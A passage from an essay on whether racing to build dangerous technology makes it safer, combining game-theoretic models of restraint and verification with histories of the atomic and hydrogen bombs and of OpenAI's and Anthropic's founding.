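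Even a very high probability that someone else will build the technology does not always justify entry. With the other figures unchanged, abstaining is better whenever that probability falls below about 0.83. For a technology that does not exist, nobody can estimate the probability accurately enough to tell 0.83 from 0.9. The people making the estimate often want to start the laboratory themselves, and they may easily believe that they would be more careful than their rivals. If a second cautious laboratory reasons the same way and also enters, each puts pressure on the other to hurry.

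### When verification is enough

The example treats the rivals' behaviour as chance, but rivals also watch what others do and decide how to respond. Whether two developers can hold back together depends on what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back. The tables below rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with your result first and your rival's second.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side would most like to be the only one that builds.

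| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You build** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If your rival holds back, building gives you 4 instead of 3. If your rival builds, building gives you 2 instead of 1. So you build either way. Your rival does too, and you both get 2 when you could both have had 3 by holding back.

In an *assurance game*, each side most prefers that both hold back, perhaps because it thinks the technology would probably kill its builders too.

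| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You build** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each side does better to hold back if its rival does, and to build if its rival builds. Two outcomes are stable: both hold back, or both build because each expects the other to.

Verification can be enough in the assurance game. Once inspectors show each side that the other is holding back, neither has any reason to build. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that knows the other is holding back can get 4 by building, so the agreement also needs a penalty or a reward. A fine worth 2 would reduce the payoff from building alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 from holding back, but inspectors would still be needed to show when to impose it. If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of losing the other's future cooperation can deter cheating as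 a fine would. That threat is weak if whoever builds first gains a permanent lead.

Even in an assurance game, where each side prefers joint restraint, inspectors must detect cheating while the other side still has time to respond if restraint is to hold. Each side must also believe that the other prefers joint restraint. A government that fears a weapon may be facing another that wants to use it for conquest, and inspections alone won't satisfy both.

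People who argue about a race to build advanced AI often disagree about which game describes it. The race looks like a prisoner's dilemma if the winner would become immensely rich and powerful. It looks like an assurance game only to people who believe that the first such system would probably kill everyone, including its makers.

### A model of a race to build AI

In both tables the only choice is whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team builds and chooses how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is high, capability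 affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

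The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the reduction only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

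With *µ* and enmity (*e*) both set at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and making agreements that would let teams move away from a dangerous equilibrium.

They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams at full enmity each know their own capability, or both know each other's as well, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 50 per cent if they know neither. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own, the weak teams take the risks. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the amount of enmity and the importance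 of skill.

Inspectors could check a team's precautions without telling its rivals how far it has got, so this result need not count against verification. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also has a drawback, because it can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. In 2013 they thought that real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish test scores for their models.

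Extra teams usually make the outcome worse. When no team knows any team's capability, adding a third team to a race between two at full enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a larger race is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

This result is a warning to anyone who plans to enter a race to make it safer, but it doesn't refute the plan, because all the teams in the model have the same values and choose safety by the same rule, so none can be unusually careful. Teams also can't abstain, and precautions never help them work faster. The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, but its percentages are not estimates for any real race.

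### Can the belief make itself true?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a side builds no matter what it expects its rival to do, so talk of inevitability doesn't change its choice. In an assurance game, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the numbers in the second table measure how much each result is worth, a side does best to hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one half, and to build when it thinks the chance is lower. Someone who persuades each side that the other is bound to build can therefore cause both to build, which will make the prediction look correct.

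Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that something like this is happening with AGI. They trace the belief back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and later predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge became the first to claim in print that a *singularity* was inevitable. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life beyond prediction. Ten years later he argued that competition made it inevitable, because the advantages of superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to have them first.

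More cautious writers, such as Bostrom, treat AGI as likely rather than certain, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the older belief in its inevitability still affects their estimates. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, and about 68 per cent of the respondents to one survey came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on AGI probably already take the prospect seriously. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

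They argue that believing AGI is inevitable helps bring it about, but they don't measure this effect. The history they give suggests that belief alone can't do much, since people predicted a singularity for decades before any company spent billions of dollars on AGI. The race also required computing power and working methods. Rapid progress since then doesn't settle the question either, because we would expect it both if AGI were inevitable and if investors were funding it because they thought it was.

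The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles. Around 1960, American missiles typically landed more than a mile from their targets. By the late 1980s, the best landed within a few hundred feet. MacKenzie argues that this happened because particular people wanted it, not because machines ordinarily improve over time. Guidance engineers had to win over officials who doubted them, and the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy cared less about accuracy because it at first expected to fire at cities.

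Airliners navigated with instruments similar to those in missiles. Once these were accurate enough, airlines wanted reliability and lower costs more than further accuracy, so accuracy improved much less. MacKenzie describes this kind of development as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers and their funders put effort into the improvements they expect. The airliners are good evidence that missiles did not have to become so accurate. They are also evidence that demand mattered, since the Air Force, unlike the airlines, had a use for the extra accuracy, whatever either believed about the future of gyroscopes.

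### What senators heard

Lawmakers who think a technology can't be stopped may not try to stop it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI, which a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by profession and grouped their statements into themes. Industry representatives often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are protecting American values by building it. Senators took up these themes.

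William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke as if his company's only choices were to release its systems gradually or to build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that this leaves out the option of not building such a system.

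Among senators, belief in inevitability most clearly affected the reasoning of Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Some experts had signed a letter asking developers to pause, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the hearing where he responded to the request. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said, and compared AI to a gold rush in which there were no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat laws that would slow AI as impossible.

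Blumenthal predicted that developers would not pause, citing competition and a lack of rules. The lack of rules is a reason to pass some, and later in 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models. His belief seems to have made him dismiss a pause but not give up on regulation.

Leach also thinks the industry contradicted itself by calling AI unstoppable while warning that regulation could stall it. The claims are compatible if the industry meant that AI would arrive anyway but American firms might lose their lead. That version gives senators a reason to avoid regulating American firms, but also a reason to seek an agreement with other countries.

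One researcher chose and grouped these passages, and the method can't show what the senators would have thought if nobody had mentioned inevitability. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry (ten of sixteen), but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, so the industry's exact share is unclear.

### How developers and their critics write

Executives also make the claim outside official hearings. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Altman placed AI in a sequence from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age". He summed up a long history of disputed research and expensive bets as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such phrases make the decisions of particular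 companies and investors look like the next step in human history, so that other possible futures are never discussed.

There is better evidence that Altman believes AGI can't be prevented than that Amodei does. The Amodei passage Barkett relies on most is about democracy and the rule of law, not about whether anyone can prevent AGI. Amodei wrote that humanity was already heading towards both, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there sooner.

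Barkett acknowledges the simpler explanation that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett considers this correct but incomplete, because the essays also help create the authority with which the executives speak. Close reading can't show how much the essays achieve because, as Barkett says, it is evidence of what the writers were attempting and not of whether readers believed them.

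Critics of the industry use similar language, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). The paper compares one text from each of three camps and finds determinism in all three, since each presents one future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity unless governments built an "off switch" for its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that technology and free markets would solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as discrimination, argued that AI would keep serving the powerful unless communities took control of research.

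Warning that a disaster will happen unless people act is different from believing that it is inevitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked governments to halt development because it thought they could do so, and the Distributed AI Research Institute says explicitly that people may refuse to build a harmful system. Both positions are closer to a call for action than to the view of Mechanize's founders, who argue that the path is already fixed.

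Bareis and Katzenbach found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that a country can lock itself into a course this way, because its government then needs a return on the money it has spent and has to keep the promises it has made. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who discuss the study, see similar assumptions in later policies but say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers.

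### Competition without the rhetoric

Developers face pressure from real competitors whether or not anyone believes AGI is inevitable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because a rival might win, and belief in inevitability plays no part. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, except when it had a significant lead over competitors. That decision makes sense as a response to competitive pressure even if nobody at the company thinks AGI is inevitable.

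I think this reply is right about the pressure, but the pressure comes partly from expectations. A laboratory's rivals can afford to race because investors expect the technology to work and make money. A government may fear a foreign programme that is weaker than it thinks, just as the German bomb programme turned out to be weaker than physicists had feared. None of the studies of AI separates the influence of belief in inevitability from that of profits and rivals. Doing so would require finding cases where the belief changed while the profits and rivals stayed the same.

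How a developer describes the competition can also affect what its rivals do. A developer that says "we will stop if our rivals stop, and inspectors may check" admits that it won't stop alone, but gives its rivals a reason to think that joint restraint is possible. Saying "nobody can stop this" gives them a reason to keep building. The choice between these statements could decide whether the race happens in an assurance game, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

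## Does building the technology first make it safer?

Many people who feared a technology have gone on to build it, usually for one of four reasons. Some thought a worse actor would otherwise build it first. Some thought builders would have more say over the rules. Others believed that researchers could understand the danger only by studying the real thing, or hoped that steady progress now would prevent a sudden jump later that left society no time to adapt.

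In AI, the first reason goes back at least to 25 May 2015, when Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not", according to the court record published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

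A month later Altman gave a version of the second reason. He and Musk had been discussing an open letter about regulating AI, and Altman proposed waiting to release it until the new laboratory was running. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he would then release it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". He evidently thought a call for rules would be taken more seriously if it came from people who were building AI.

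*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, argued that some serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need an institution that can afford to build those models.

Altman gave the fourth reason in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay. If developers held back for ten years while computer chips kept improving, whoever started again could use ten years' worth of extra computing power at once, and AI might improve faster than anyone could test it. Developers who start early use the extra computing power as it becomes available. But this argument assumes that chips would improve at about the same rate without the developers' money. In July 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to go from 600 of the specialised chips used to train AI to 5,000 as soon as possible, to increase spending on hardware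 exponentially, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", according to emails released by OpenAI (2024). Orders like these pay for more factories and better chips, so a race can add to the computing power that makes a sudden jump possible.

### People who welcome speed

Altman and Sutskever said they were worried about AI, but other people want to accelerate it because they think it will do far more good than harm. The best known are the *effective accelerationists*, or e/acc, a loose online movement that formed in 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified one of its founders, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who ran an AI hardware company. The movement's early texts describe technological growth as part of a natural tendency for living things to capture and use more and more energy, and describe attempts to control that growth centrally as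 futile or harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a sympathiser, argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

People who speed up development because they fear a rival accept that the technology could cause a catastrophe. They should therefore be willing to stop if that rival drops out, and they should welcome a rule that binds everyone. Effective accelerationists have no reason to do either, because they mostly reject the claim that a catastrophe is possible.

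The groups can be hard to tell apart because both hire the same engineers and buy the same chips. Their arguments also overlap. Many effective accelerationists say the real danger is that a few people will control AI, and Altman told Musk in June 2015 that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. A developer's actions once its original reason for hurrying disappears are better evidence of its motives than its earlier statements, and the atomic bomb provides a test of this kind.

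### The atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd fled Germany in 1933, and by 1939 he feared that the Germans might build an atomic bomb. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* follows the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and reached a different conclusion. According to MIRI's *New report*, she found that the letter alerted Roosevelt, who set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not appear to be why the American programme later sped up. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked her conclusions.

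In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian explained to Grace why the committee mattered so little. It was supposed to fund experiments to help determine whether bombs or reactors were feasible during the war. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors probably were, but that bombs would probably take too much effort. Then a British committee reported that the United States might not find a bomb very hard to build, but the American committee's chairman did not pass the report on. A British emissary who came to find out what had happened to it spent his time persuading American science administrators, above all Vannevar Bush, that the report was right. Bush took control of the research and sped it up, and in late 1942 the army was brought in to produce bombs.

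Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a different time if Szilárd and Einstein had never written to Roosevelt. He calls this view speculative and stronger than most historians'. If he is right, the replacement argument applies to Szilárd, since other people would have brought fission to the government's attention.

Fear of Germany sped up the atomic bomb. In 1940, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum warning that Germany might be working on the same weapon and arguing that the best reply would be to threaten it with a similar bomb. The memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee, whose report did more to turn that fear into a project than Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt did.

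The Germans were much further behind than the refugees imagined. In 1942, the year the Americans began moving to production, the German army decided a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. In the spring of 1945, German physicists were still trying to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago in December 1942. According to MIRI's summary, Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret probably slowed the Germans, but this may not have mattered much because they fell behind for other reasons.

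Szilárd's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months before, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But reasonable fears can start a race in which only one side is seriously competing. The Allies did not find good evidence until late 1944 that Germany was not seriously pursuing a bomb.

### Why Rotblat left and most of his colleagues stayed

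Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In a 1985 article, reposted in part by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, he says he took part because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies should use it, even against the Germans.

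In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, admits in *Rotblat Account* that he may not have remembered the exact words, but says the meaning was clear. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

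Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. He says the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

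This is one man's recollection after forty years, and he had reason to think well of his own choice. But the reasons he reports are believable because they are ordinary. After a project begins as a defence against one enemy, its staff come to enjoy the work and officials find another enemy.

Rotblat's departure also had little chance of influencing anyone, because his colleagues did not know why he left. Jonathan Glover, the philosopher who studied the replacement argument, hoped that one refusal might encourage others, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

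The United States built the atomic bomb to get ahead of Germany, and in August 1945 it dropped two on Japan, which had no such weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It was a copy of the American design, according to *The Race Accelerates*, an account by Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who had access to closed archives. The American project had ended up providing a design for a different rival to copy.

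Whether building the atomic bomb first made the world safer depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, and a world in which only Stalin had one might have been worse. But few of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany had that comparison in mind. Vannevar Bush, at least, warned President Harry Truman in September 1945 that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world".

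### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later American officials faced the choice again, and this time they argued about it beforehand. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. It can be made as large as anyone can deliver. The physicist Edward Teller had been pressing for the Super for years. After the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told his fellow commissioners that the time had come for a "quantum jump", according to The New York Review of Books.

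The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. In the committee's report of 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949), all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. The committee did want more uranium and plutonium, and more atomic bombs for use on the battlefield.

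Six of the eight committee members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They said that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that restraint would set an example. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, wanted to invite all nations to join in a pledge. They thought that even without inspectors, other countries would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

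Truman rejected the advice. On 31 January 1950 he directed the commission to continue work on the Super. About six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says the Fuchs case definitely influenced the second order, but leaves open whether it affected the first.

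| Date | Test | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb, too complicated to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet "Layer Cake", partly a fusion weapon, small enough to drop from an aircraft | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo", readily adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | Over 1 megaton, deliberately reduced by about half |

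The United States had a true hydrogen bomb about three years before the Soviet Union. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later asked what would have happened if the United States had waited. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested the Layer Cake in August 1953. The United States would have detected the test and started a crash programme. York thought that, with faster computers and three more years of research, it would have had a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

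In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955, putting the United States at most about five months behind. That lag would hardly have mattered, because going from a first test to a large number of weapons takes several years. Meanwhile, the Americans would have had far more atomic bombs, including a half-megaton bomb they tested in 1952. In the case York considered most probable, the Soviet bomb would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958, because its designers could not have learned from American tests that a better design existed.

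York also thought that if restraint had delayed the hydrogen bomb until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, the two leaders might have agreed to limit it. He put the chance at much less than even, but thought the benefit was large enough to justify some risk.

The best-known reply comes from Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes him as writing in 1989 that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood the new weapon's potential and would never have given it up. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick, stupidity or weakness, and exploited it. The Soviet programme was certainly not just a reaction to Truman, because one Soviet group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946 and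 Sakharov's group joined in June 1948.

Sakharov's reply is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would have followed a good example. It does little to weaken York's main argument, in which he already assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead. It also has little bearing on York's more hopeful case, because Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors had Beria shot that December.

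York's prediction of a long Soviet delay is weaker. He suggested that Soviet scientists might have learned something useful by analysing the fallout from Mike, but Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports evidence from the Soviet archives that they learned nothing of interest from that test. Goncharov says they had begun looking for a two-stage design, the kind that eventually worked, before Mike exploded. But he also says that Bravo finally convinced them an effective design existed. They found it within weeks, in March and April 1954. Without the American tests they would probably have taken longer, though perhaps not the years that York predicted.

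American acceleration also made the Soviet Union hurry. The physicist Hans Bethe warned in 1952 that publicly intensifying the American effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". The archives suggest that Truman's decision spurred Soviet work, although an older *Research note* that supports York's analysis observes that Soviet writers did not mention it as a stimulus. Goncharov found that a Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that the government approved an expanded programme on 26 February 1950. A month after the Mike test, Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort". Holloway concludes that Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests all made Soviet work more urgent.

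York had the advantage of hindsight. Before August 1953 the Americans had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, so Truman could not know that waiting would do little harm. He would have had to hold back for more than three years while Teller and his allies warned that the Soviets might be ahead. But the Advisory Committee had already given the main reason this risk was acceptable, which was that the United States could retaliate with the weapons it had. Its argument did not depend on knowing how far the Soviets had got.

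The hydrogen bomb is better evidence than the atomic bomb against building a dangerous technology first. In 1940 nobody had a weapon that could deter a German atomic bomb, but by 1950 the United States had atomic bombs that could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Building the hydrogen bomb first gained the United States a short lead but sped up the race. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on whether a developer that comes second would have a comparable deterrent. People who expect the first AGI to give its owner permanent control think it would not.

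### How OpenAI became a competitor

Like the refugee physicists, OpenAI's founders feared a rival from the start. They announced the laboratory in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that it could pursue AI for everyone's benefit without having to make money. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

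That same month he told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to win, but a laboratory that always assumes its rivals are close will never lack a reason to hurry. A company that entered the race because it was dangerous could therefore repeat the mistake about the German bomb by following this advice.

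The founders also planned to share their research. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that sharing it might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. So in its early years OpenAI shared its results with rivals partly to compete with them for staff.

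By 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. They began to plan a for-profit company and quarrelled over who would control it. That September Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". All three feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create one, but Sutskever and Brockman also feared that the proposed company would let Musk do the same. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft that summer. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

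DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", so the company was not an obviously careless rival. OpenAI's founders mostly objected to one company having so much power. People who all take the danger seriously can therefore compete to build the technology before someone worse does, as long as each group trusts itself more than the rest.

### How Anthropic left OpenAI

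Anthropic's founders made a similar judgement about OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He later said the group had been unusually convinced that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that making them larger would not be enough to make them safe.

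Some of the founders had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and had published research showing that such models improved predictably with scale. Other companies could conclude from that research that spending more money would probably produce better models, so these founders had helped to start the race that the group was now trying to make safer.

Anthropic showed real restraint at first. It had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It could have gone first, but it used Claude for safety research instead. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI started the public race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when other chatbots were already available.

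### What the safety-minded laboratories achieved

These laboratories have produced useful safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The method was meant for goals that are hard to write down, and the collaboration showed that rival laboratories could work together on safety. Developers later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. But it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a huge number of users. That popularity did more than anything else to bring investors into the race, and it gave companies a reason to build more models.

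In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. This is some of the best evidence that a cautious company can influence its competitors. Outsiders could also now compare each company's promises with its actions. However, the promises were voluntary, and Anthropic has since weakened its pledge to pause.

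The laboratories did gain access to policymakers. Altman and Amodei both testified to the US Senate in 2023, and in July that year OpenAI and Anthropic were among seven companies that promised the White House they would test their models before release. It is less clear that they used this access to get stricter rules. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that the new laboratory, which became OpenAI, would "aggressively support all regulation". Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. A company with access to policymakers has its own interests, which may have changed since it sought that access.

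Critics say that each new laboratory added a competitor and sped everyone up. Their best evidence is that OpenAI pushed Google into being less cautious by releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders had started the laboratory because they didn't trust Google with AI. Google had shown a similar chatbot in 2021 but had not released it to the general public, partly because it was worried about its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", and by February 2023 the company had announced its own chatbot. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

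Defenders can reply that somebody else would soon have released a good chatbot, and they are probably right. Google had already published the design that all these language models use, and computing power was getting cheaper. But a delay of even a year or two would have given safety researchers and governments more time, and nobody knows how long the delay would have been. The case for entering also depends on how much safer the new laboratory's AI would be than its rivals', which nobody has measured.

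Rotblat had a condition for leaving, and he left when it was met. OpenAI set a similar condition in its charter of April 2018. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better than even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides when the condition has been met, and it would have to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. Its founders had started the company because they did not trust the laboratory that was ahead at the time.

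## Can knowledge and materials be kept from spreading?

While Leo Szilárd was urging the American government to look into an atomic bomb, he was also trying to keep the physics from Germany. He had begun years earlier in London, where he filed a patent on a chain reaction in 1934. In such a reaction, a neutron makes an atom release two or more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by warning that the reaction might produce explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

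Nobody had discovered fission yet, and Szilárd didn't know which element would react this way. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the patent as the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd never expected it to stop the Germans and wanted it to interest the British authorities in funding research. According to MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, the patent achieved neither aim.

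### The appeal of 1939

The discovery of fission gave Szilárd a reaction that might work. When he asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

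By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted the plan would work.

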